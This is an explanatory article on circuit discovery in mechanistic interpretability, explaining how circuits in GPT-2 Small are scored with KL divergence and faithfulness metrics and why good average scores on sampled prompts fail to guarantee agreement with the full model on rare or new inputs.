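# Why a circuit that matches a model on sampled data may not match it on new inputs

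## What is a circuit, and how is its match to the model scored?

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs come out right. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and reading the weights one by one explains very little. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to recover those rules by examining the network's internal parts. One of its main tools is the circuit, a sub-model made of the few components and connections that seem to produce one particular behaviour. The intact network is called the full model, and the components left out of the circuit are called the excluded components.

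*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "circuit hypothesis" to the idea that a large language model carries out each of its abilities mainly through a small subnetwork, called a circuit. If the hypothesis holds, researchers can study one ability through a few dozen parts instead of the whole model. This only helps if the circuit behaves as the full model does, so researchers run both on a set of inputs and score how closely the outputs agree. Whether a good score holds on other inputs depends on what the score measures and how researchers used it to find the circuit.

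### The model as a graph

The field's most common test case is indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right next word is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model rated the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts a prompt as correct only when the model rates "Mary" above every other word, not just above "John". A circuit for the task should reproduce the model's errors too, since the aim is to match the model.

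GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Twelve layers update the streams in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single token. Each head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the logits to probabilities.

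Components only add to the stream, so the input to each one is the sum of the original encoding of the text and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a computation graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output, and an edge from node u to node v stands for u's output as one term in v's input. The number of edges depends on how researchers draw the graph. For GPT-2 Small, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, while Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) work with 32,923 in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. A finer graph, with a node for each neuron or each token position, allows a more specific explanation but takes longer to search.

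In these terms, a circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output and leaves out most of the rest. The one that Wang and colleagues found by hand uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each only at certain token positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Its core works in three steps. One group of heads acts at the second "John" and signals that this name has already appeared. Another group reads the signal at the end of the prompt and directs the last group's attention away from both occurrences of "John". The last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. A further set of heads makes the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, since training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

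### Filling in for the missing parts

A subgraph cannot run by itself, because if the edge from u to v is removed, v still needs a value in place of u's contribution. Researchers supply this value by ablation, which means replacing the activations (the output numbers) of the excluded components with values that should carry no information about the task.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of a signal as a fixed offset. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information that one name occurs twice. Resampling uses the activation from a run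 of the full model on one other prompt, called the corrupted prompt. For the Mary and John example, Hanna and colleagues would change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", after which the model gives "Mary" and "John" about equal probability. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself. The choice among the three methods can change the score of the same circuit.

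With resampling, running a circuit means giving each node v this input:

input(v) = sum over all earlier nodes u of [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

Here i(u,v) is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, z(u) is u's output in the current run, and z′(u) is u's output on the corrupted prompt. If every edge is in the circuit, the formula reproduces the full model's run on the original prompt. If no edge is, it reproduces the full model's run on the corrupted prompt. If only some edges are, a node inside the circuit may receive a mixture of current and corrupted outputs, so its own output also differs from what it would be in the full model.

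### Two ways to score the match

The first measure compares the whole output of the circuit with the whole output of the full model. Write p(w) for the probability that the full model gives to the next word w, and q(w) for the probability that the circuit gives it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(model‖circuit) = sum over all words w of p(w) · ln( p(w) / q(w) )

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the circuit gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The first word contributes 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.7) = 0.107 and the second contributes 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081, so the divergence is about 0.026 nats. A single word can contribute a negative amount, but the total is never below zero, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the model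 and the circuit changes the result, in this case to 0.028 nats. The divergence has no upper limit, because it can become arbitrarily large when a word that is likely under the full model is almost impossible under the circuit.

Raising e to the power of the divergence makes these numbers easier to interpret. The result is the ratio of the full model's probability for a word to the circuit's, averaged as a geometric mean over words sampled from the full model. A divergence of 0.026 nats gives a ratio of 1.03. When Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the 26-head circuit as a graph of 1,041 edges, its average divergence from GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task was 0.44 nats, a ratio of about 1.55.

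The second measure looks only at how well the circuit does the task. It needs a performance metric m. For indirect object identification this is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over the prompts. Write G for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with everything ablated. The faithfulness score is then

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

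Suppose the circuit reaches a logit difference of 2.4, the full model 3.0, and the fully ablated model 0.5. The score is (2.4 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.76, so the circuit recovers 76% of the performance lost to full ablation. Without the baseline, the ratio would be 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80, and a circuit no better than the fully ablated model would still score 0.17. Some published figures leave out the baseline. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit reaches 87% of the full model's performance, which is the plain ratio, since the circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

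Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the faithfulness score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It goes above 1 when the circuit does the task better than the full model, which is easy to cause by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. The score also depends only on the logits of the two names. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.03 and all other words together 0.37, while the circuit gives them 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79. Both make "Mary" twenty times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same and the faithfulness score is exactly 1. But the KL divergence is 0.41 nats, even if the other words keep the same relative proportions.

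Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence because it applies to any next-word prediction without someone having to specify a right and a wrong answer, and because it penalises a circuit for overshooting as well as for falling short. In an early version of their search that maximised the logit difference, that difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run. Such a search also discards the heads that oppose the right answer, since cutting them raises the logit difference. With KL divergence the search did recover these heads, but only at very strict settings, which also brought in many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

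### How a search picks the edges

Wang and colleagues found a circuit by hand through a long series of experiments. Conmy and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs a set of prompts for the task (the discovery set), a corrupted counterpart for each prompt, and a threshold τ. It then works as follows.

1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit. Its divergence from the full model is zero.
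2. Go through the nodes from the output back towards the input. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Ablate the edge provisionally, run the circuit on every prompt in the discovery set, and compute the average KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the average has risen by less than τ compared with its value before the cut, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

The edges that remain at the end form the circuit. Suppose τ is 0.0575, the value that Conmy and colleagues used for their main indirect object circuit. Cutting one edge raises the average divergence from 0 to 0.02, so that edge is removed. Cutting the next would raise it from 0.02 to 0.10, an increase of 0.08, so that edge stays. Cutting a third raises it from 0.02 to 0.07, an increase of 0.05, so that edge is removed even though the total is now above τ. The threshold limits the increase from each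 cut, but not the total. The order of the cuts can also matter, because earlier cuts change the circuit in which each later edge is tested.

In that run the discovery set held 50 prompts, all from one template. Using a somewhat simplified graph, the algorithm kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. With τ at 0.00398 it kept 443 edges. The size of a circuit, and to some extent its contents, therefore depend on τ, which the researcher picks.

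Testing each edge separately takes a lot of compute in large models, and three later methods avoid it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) uses edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of ablating an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient, the local slope of the task metric. EAP estimates the effects of all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, averages the estimates over the prompts, and keeps the k edges with the largest values. The estimates are rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

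That slope can be zero at the original prompt even when a larger change would matter. With KL divergence it is always zero there, because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. EAP-IG, by Hanna and colleagues, therefore averages the slope over five points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the original one.

Edge pruning learns which edges to keep. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its original and corrupted activations. They adjust all the masks together by gradient descent to lower the KL divergence, with a penalty that favors removing edges. They then round each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with masks of 1 form the circuit.

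All four methods average over a finite set of prompts. ACDC decides each cut by the mean divergence on the discovery set, EAP and EAP-IG average their edge scores over that set, and edge pruning lowers the mean divergence on its training prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues write the edge pruning objective as an expected value over the whole task distribution, but for the 30-template version of indirect object identification they trained the masks on 200 prompts. None of the methods has a term for the worst prompt or for prompts that the researcher did not supply.

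### What a score can stand for

Empirical fidelity is agreement between the circuit and the full model as measured on a finite set of inputs. Faithfulness is their agreement on the inputs that a claim is about, tested or not. The literature often uses "faithfulness" for both, and the formula above is called faithfulness although it measures empirical fidelity. The statement that a circuit "has a KL divergence of 0.44" may refer to any of three quantities.

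The narrowest score is the average over the sample itself, the 50 or 200 prompts. We can compute it exactly, but it is biased as evidence about other prompts if the same sample was used to find the circuit, because the search chose edges that made this number small. Bhaskar and colleagues write that earlier work scored circuits on the examples used to find them. This is slightly too broad, since Conmy and colleagues used held-out prompts for one of their tasks, but the practice was common. Bhaskar and colleagues set aside 36,084 prompts for their final test on indirect object identification.

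A held-out set of this kind, made up of separate prompts from the same source, is used to estimate the circuit's average score over that source. The source is whatever produces the prompts, such as the generator that Wang and colleagues built, which fills 15 templates with random names, places and objects. If the held-out prompts are independent random draws from the source, the standard error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts.

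Shi and colleagues apply a related equivalence test to the source, checking whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random task input. The only circuits that passed were two deliberately built into synthetic models, while all four from trained models failed, including the indirect object circuit. The test is strict enough that a circuit performing slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails, so failing does not show that the average gap is large.

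The broadest kind of match is agreement on every input of interest. This is a claim about the largest divergence between circuit and model over a stated set of inputs, and the average divergence does not usefully bound it. More sampling helps only up to a point. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculate that 1,282 independently drawn prompts are enough for the 96th percentile of the sampled divergences to be, with 95% probability, at or above the true 95th percentile for the distribution they were drawn from. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution of divergences, but it does not bound the divergence on the worst 5% of prompts, and it applies only to the distribution that was sampled.

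The inputs of interest may also include some that the source never produces. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of their usual prompt, so that both names occur twice. The task is still indirect object identification, but the full model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Their generator never produces such prompts, and they left the circuit's behaviour on them to future work. A single prompt with a large divergence refutes a claim about every input, but proving the claim requires testing every input, which is possible only if the set is small enough.

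## Why does a perfect score on a sample leave other inputs undetermined?

A circuit keeps some of the full model's trained components unchanged and ablates the rest, replacing their activations. It can differ from the full model only through the ablated components. Whether a good score carries over to a new input depends on what those components do on that input, which a score on other inputs does not measure.

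### Where the error comes from

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a notation that makes the point exact. Write f(x | a) for the output on input x when the circuit's components compute normally and the excluded components stay fixed at activations a. Let h(x) stand for the activations that the excluded components have when the full model runs on x, and r(x) for the replacements that ablation supplies. Then

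full model on x = f(x | h(x))

circuit on x = f(x | r(x))

The first line holds because a component computes the correct output when it receives the correct input from every earlier component, and this applies at each layer in turn. The two lines differ only in h(x) and r(x). If these are equal, the circuit and the full model give identical outputs, even if x was never tested. If they are unequal, the circuit's output is wrong only to the extent that the difference reaches it. Later components may be insensitive to the difference, or the differences in two excluded components may cancel.

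The ablation method determines the prompts on which a circuit can omit a component without lowering its score. Under zero ablation, these are the prompts where the component's output is zero. Under mean ablation, they are the prompts where its output equals its average, and under resampling, those where its output is the same on the original and corrupted prompts. Shi and colleagues give an example of resampling in a date-completion task. The original prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and the corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973. Any component whose output does not depend on the last two digits of the starting year has the same activations on both prompts, so the circuit can omit it without lowering the score.

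A component can have almost no effect on one kind of text and a large effect on another. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied one attention head (head 25 in layer 16) of Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's next-token loss hardly changed on Wikipedia text but rose sharply on code from GitHub. On Wikipedia text, the head puts nearly all its attention on the first token, whose contribution is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A circuit search on Wikipedia text alone would give no reason to keep the head. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads also switch on and off with the context, though the conditions are often harder to describe.

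They also trained a one-layer transformer from scratch on a synthetic task that produces this pattern. The model reads characters and predicts the next one. After most characters, the next one follows fixed probabilities, but after "t", "e" or a space, the correct answer is a copy of the character before. In the trained model, the MLP handles the ordinary characters and the attention head handles the copying. Setting the head to zero did not change the loss on ordinary characters, but it made the loss on copying worse than random guessing. A circuit consisting of the MLP alone would look faultless on a sample without "t", "e" or spaces.

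The effect of an edge also varies within a single task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. An edge's importance therefore depends on the prompt, and the average that a search computes describes the prompts used to compute it.

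### A dropped path with a rare trigger

A circuit can score perfectly on a sample and still behave very differently from the model on other inputs. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the logit of the first minus the logit of the second determines their probabilities. A main path always adds 3 to this difference. A side path subtracts 6 when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular rare word, and otherwise adds nothing. The circuit keeps the main path and replaces the side path's output with zero.

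Without the trigger, the full model and the circuit both have a logit difference of 3. Both give the first word a probability of 0.953, and the KL divergence is exactly zero. With the trigger, the full model's logit difference is 3 − 6 = −3, so it gives the first word a probability of 0.047, while the circuit still gives 0.953. The divergence is then

0.047 · ln(0.047/0.953) + 0.953 · ln(0.953/0.047) = 0.047 · (−3) + 0.953 · 3 ≈ 2.72 nats

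On these prompts the circuit confidently picks the word that the full model rejects. The average divergence depends entirely on how often the trigger appears:

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Average KL divergence (nats) | Chance that 1,000 prompts contain no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00027 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.027 | 0.00004 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.36 | practically 0 |

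The model and the circuit are the same in every row. If the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 prompts, a researcher would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 prompts contain no trigger, every measured divergence is zero. The standard error calculated from them is also zero, so it doesn't show that the sample missed the trigger.

Every search method from the previous section would drop the side path if the discovery set had no trigger. ACDC would cut it because removing it raises the average divergence by zero, which is below any threshold. EAP and EAP-IG would give the edge a score of zero because they multiply a gradient by the activation change, which is zero. In edge pruning, the divergence would be the same for any value of the edge's mask, so only the penalty would act on the mask, pushing it toward removal.

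ACDC can remove the side path even when the sample includes a trigger. In their main indirect object run, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts and a threshold of 0.0575 nats. If one of those prompts contained the trigger, cutting the side path would raise the average by 2.72/50 = 0.054 nats, which is below the threshold, so ACDC would still remove it.

### Four gaps between a score and a claim

A claim about new inputs that rests on a low divergence over the discovery set has to cross up to four gaps:

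- Selection on the discovery set: the search chose the circuit for its score on these same prompts.
- Sample to source: the average over a sample differs by chance from the average over the source.
- Average to worst case: a low average leaves room for large divergences on rare prompts.
- Source to new source: the claim may cover prompts that the source produces rarely or never.

### What selection costs, and how a held-out set repairs it

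Learning theory limits the effect of selection by counting the circuits that the search could have returned. The result needs a loss with an upper limit, which KL divergence lacks, so take the divergence on each prompt and count anything above 1 nat as 1. Call the average of this clipped loss over the source R, and its average over m independently drawn prompts R̂. For one circuit that the researcher fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality states that R̂ falls short of R by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2mε²). If there are M possible circuits, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most M times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound, which Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, state for a general bounded loss:

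R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(M/δ) / (2m) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

This holds for all M circuits at once, so it also holds for whichever one the search picks.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and each is either in or out of a circuit. The number of possible circuits, M, is therefore at most 2 to the power 32,491, and ln M is about 22,521. To bring the gap down to 0.1 with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the discovery set needs (22,521 + 3) / (2 · 0.1²), or about 1.13 million prompts. This is roughly 35 prompts per edge, so larger graphs need more prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a code model from Meta. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own nodes, which makes the graphs much larger.

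 The table applies the same formula to each.

| Computation graph | Edges | Prompts needed for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,491 | 1.13 million |
| GPT-2 Small, separate nodes for each token position | about 593,000 | 21 million |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.88 million | 134 million |
| Llama-3-8B, separate nodes for each token position | about 25.7 million | 890 million |

Discovery sets are much smaller than this. Conmy and colleagues used 100 prompts for a task about completing years. With 100 prompts, the bound adds 10.6 to a loss that cannot exceed 1, so it gives no information. Fixing the circuit's size in advance reduces the number of prompts required, since far fewer subgraphs have exactly 1,000 edges, but the bound would still require about 223,000 prompts for GPT-2 Small.

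The real gap may be small even when the bound is uninformative, because the bound has to cover a search for lucky matches among all possible subgraphs, and actual searches are less thorough. Still, some overfitting is likely. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's EAP score across prompts is often larger than its mean. Among tens of thousands of edges, some will get a high average by chance, and a rule that keeps the top k edges favours those.

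Choosing between finished circuits by their scores can also go wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed. Among circuits of equal size from the same method, some had better faithfulness scores than others but behaved worse on held-out prompts.

A held-out set fixes the selection problem. Walker and Lomuscio explain that the factor M drops out when the network is chosen without using the sample that scores it. With M = 1, limiting the gap to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 150 prompts instead of 1.13 million. The 36,084 prompts that Bhaskar and colleagues set aside limit the gap to less than 0.007. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a study of extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer edges, reports accuracy on a sealed split of 1,000 examples, enough to limit the gap to about 0.04.

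Testing on a held-out set fixes this problem only if the set plays no part in choosing the circuit. If a researcher scores 100 candidates on it and reports the best, M becomes 100, and the same guarantee takes 380 prompts. That is still a fairly small number, but the guarantee holds only if M includes every candidate the researcher scored.

### Why a good average does not limit the worst prompt

A held-out set gives a guarantee about the average divergence. In the trigger example, where 1 prompt in 10,000 has the trigger, a held-out set of 36,084 prompts would have a 97% chance of containing at least one trigger, and the expected number is between three and four. The average divergence would still be about 0.00027 nats, which a table with three decimals would show as 0.000. That estimate is accurate even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt that has the trigger.

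An average limits how common large divergences can be. Since divergence is never negative, the share of prompts with a divergence of t or more is at most the average divided by t (Markov's inequality). With an average of 0.00027 nats, at most 1 prompt in 10,000 can reach 2.72 nats, which is the share in the example. The indirect object circuit's average is 0.44 nats, so up to 22% of prompts could have a divergence of 2 nats or more.

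The limit is much weaker for a single prompt. If the source produces prompt x with probability P(x), the divergence on x is at most the average divided by P(x). If the source produces a million prompts with equal probability, one of them can therefore have a divergence a million times the average. A percentile bound does not cover a prompt that rare either.

### What happens when the inputs come from somewhere else

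Let P be the source that produced the discovery and held-out sets, and Q a new source. The average divergence under Q is a reweighted version of the average under P:

E_Q[KL] = Σ Q(x) · KL(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · KL(x) ≤ sup(Q/P) · E_P[KL]

In the density-ratio bound, sup(Q/P) is the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) over all inputs, which is the largest factor by which any input becomes more common in the new source.

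In the trigger example, suppose the trigger appears in 1 prompt out of 10,000 under P and in half of the prompts under Q, with no other change. Prompts with the trigger become 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 times as common, and the other prompts become about half as common. The bound is 5,000 · 0.00027 ≈ 1.36 nats, which matches the true average under Q from the earlier table because all of the divergence falls on the prompts whose frequency rises the most. If the divergence were spread evenly over all prompts, the average would be the same under Q as under P, and the bound would be 5,000 times too high.

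The ratio is easy to compute for templated prompts. If a generator uses 15 templates equally often, the ratio for any one template is 15, so a circuit that averages 0.1 nats overall may average up to 1.5 nats on that template. For ordinary text, the probability of a given prompt is unknown under either source, so the ratio can't be computed.

The bound is infinite if Q includes an input that P never produces, because Q(x)/P(x) then divides by zero. This is common. The 50 prompts in the main ACDC run all came from one template, so the ratio is infinite for any new source that includes another template. It is also infinite for the variant in which Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the first name. In these cases the average under P sets no limit on how badly the circuit fails, though the circuit may still match the model on such prompts.

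Without a further assumption, no calculation on data from P can determine how closely a circuit matches its full model on inputs that P cannot produce. Even if the circuit matches on every input that P can produce, one could add a side path to the full model that outputs zero on all of those inputs and a nonzero amount on the others. Every measurement under P would stay the same, while the divergence on the other inputs could be made arbitrarily large. A larger held-out set does not help, because it contains only inputs from P.

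### Does the circuit inherit the model's ability to generalise?

One might object that such a side path is contrived, because a circuit's weights come from the full model, which learned them from a huge amount of text rather than from 50 prompts. Whatever made the full model generalise should therefore also make the circuit generalise.

The objection is right that the circuit's output exactly matches the model's on any input, tested or not, where the excluded components' activations equal their replacements. A circuit that omits only components with no part in the behaviour will therefore match the model on a wide range of new inputs. But the model's response to a new input may depend on the omitted components, as it does in the trigger example, even though the circuit there has the correct weights for everything it contains.

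Choosing what to keep also adds information. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes networks with random, untrained weights, which classify handwritten digits at chance level, about 10%. Deleting a well-chosen set of those weights, without changing the rest, raised accuracy to 80%. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), untrained networks with selected weights matched the accuracy of an ordinary dense network. The remaining weights were never trained, so the ability came from the selection. These experiments removed individual weights from image classifiers, which allows much finer choices than removing edges between attention heads. They show that selection can create a behaviour, but not how often circuit searches do this.

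*The Heuristic Core* (2024) reports several subnetworks inside a single pretrained language model that closely matched its performance on data from the original domain but differed greatly on data from outside it. Some attention heads appeared in every subnetwork that generalised, but those heads did not generalise by themselves. The subnetworks' shared weights cannot explain why they generalised differently.

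Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a related kind of simplification in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They then compressed the vectors that determine where the second attention layer attends, keeping only the directions that varied most across 1,000 training sequences. Four dimensions were enough to nearly match the original model's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified version deviated considerably.

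Friedman and colleagues suggest that the compressed vectors keep coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, and lose finer ones that matter for new structures. A feature that varies little on the sample looks unimportant, just as a silent component does. They simplified only one part of the model at a time and did not extract circuits, so their result applies to circuits only by analogy.

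A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original on new inputs. Replacing the layer's attention with a rule that attends only to the highest-scoring position needs no sample. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. This is still a failure for interpretability, because anyone who used the simplified version to predict the original's mistakes would expect too few.

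In a second experiment, with models trained on Java code, the simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. For one head that helps copy earlier words, agreement on repeated words fell from 75% on Java to as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no visible gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code. The score on the original data is therefore not enough to predict which changes in the input will lower agreement.

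## What does a low average hide within the original task?

A circuit can fail badly on some prompts from its own task and still have a good average score. With the logit difference, errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. KL divergence is never negative, so its errors cannot cancel, but a few large ones may barely change an average over thousands of small ones.

### Errors that cancel

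Suppose the full model reaches a logit difference of 3 on both prompts in a test, while the circuit reaches 5 on one and 1 on the other. The model and the circuit both average 3, so the faithfulness score is 1, although the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. If the two names were the only possible words, the full model would give the right name a probability of 0.95 on both prompts, and the circuit would give it 0.99 and 0.73. The KL divergences would be 0.05 and 0.17 nats.

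*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that the indirect object circuit matched GPT-2 Small on average but overshot on some prompts and undershot on others. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports circuits with a faithfulness of 1 on three tasks and describes them as perfectly replicating the original models' behaviour. If that score is a ratio of averages, as is usual, the circuits could still make large errors on individual prompts.

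Averaging the scores of individual prompts can give a different number from taking the ratio of the averages. Suppose that on two prompts the full model's logit differences are 4 and 1, the circuit's are 2 and 3, and the fully ablated model's are zero. The ratio of the averages is 1, but the prompts score 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Neither number shows that the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts.

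Dividing prompt by prompt can also produce extreme scores, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb to fit the noun. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of a prompt's score from 1. It was low for most prompts but reached 20 for one, even though they had searched for a separate circuit for every prompt. Extreme values came mostly from prompts where switching from the corrupted to the original text barely changed the full model's preference, so the score's denominator was close to zero.

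For example, suppose the switch moves the full model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The unfaithfulness is 20, but the gap is only 0.20. On a prompt where the full model moves by 0.80 and the circuit by 0.40, the unfaithfulness is only 0.5, but the gap is 0.40. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. Their argument is convincing for scores that divide by the model's effect on each prompt. It does not explain a large KL divergence, which is not divided by that effect.

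### The worst prompts for three published circuits

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked at the whole spread of KL divergences for three published circuits. One was the indirect object circuit. Another, also from GPT-2 Small, handles the date-completion task mentioned earlier, called greater-than because the answer must be a later year. The last comes from a four-layer transformer without MLPs, and its task is to name the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function (the docstring task).

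For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit, with resampling, on all one million combinations. They also tested a million pairs matched more strictly, as in earlier work. In the indirect object task, for instance, the corrupted prompt in these pairs kept the object and the place and changed only the names. The table gives the divergences in nats.

| Task | Pairing | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
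|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 1.65 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | mixed | 5.15 | 7.99 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | mixed | 3.91 | 6.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | mixed | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The matched rows have a fairly low average divergence but a long tail. Half of the matched indirect object pairs have a divergence of 0.42 nats or less, while the worst has 8.83 nats, about 15 standard deviations above the mean. For that pair, the full model typically gives a word about 6,800 times the probability that the circuit does.

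The average itself is bad in the mixed rows, where three quarters of the indirect object pairs have a divergence above 4 nats and the circuit fails almost everywhere. When the corrupted prompt mentions a different object and place, the excluded components feed that information into the run. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairing by arguing that the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe does not depend on the object or the place, so changing them should do no harm. This is a fair test of that mechanism, but it is harder than the original test, so the matched rows are better evidence of what an average hides under the original conditions.

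The prompts with the largest divergences look ordinary. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob have a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model's top answer is "Stephen", and the circuit's is "Jacob". The ten worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list all use the same sentence template, and in each one the full model names the right person while the circuit repeats the giver.

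The dataset has eight possible objects, but four of those ten prompts involve a kiss, three a necklace and one a ring. When the two researchers grouped the mixed sample by object, the upper percentiles were especially high for kisses and necklaces, though the circuit also did badly on some other objects. They suggest, but did not test, that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active when romantic objects appear.

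On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which was never the right answer and in most cases was not one of the clean prompt's parameters. The components excluded from the circuit had evidently carried the word into its output. A wider analysis of the docstring prompts did not confirm any general pattern behind the failures.

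The greater-than circuit held up well under matched pairing, with a maximum of 0.60 nats. In its worst cases, the circuit and the full model favored different valid answers. For sanctions that began in 1520, the full model's top answers were the round numbers 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's were 21, 23 and 22. The averages did little to predict how the three circuits differed in the tail. The indirect object circuit's mean was less than half the docstring circuit's, but its maximum was almost as large.

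### Prompts that the full model gets wrong

In the worst indirect object pairs, the model is right and the circuit is wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that the model itself gets wrong. They generated 100,000 indirect object prompts, and GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name on 884 of them. They then counted how often a circuit preferred the same name as the full model, separately for the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

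With mean ablation, the hand-made circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.956. It agreed with the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of the prompts that it got wrong. Because errors were rare, overall agreement was still about 98.8%. A program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts and reproduce none of its errors.

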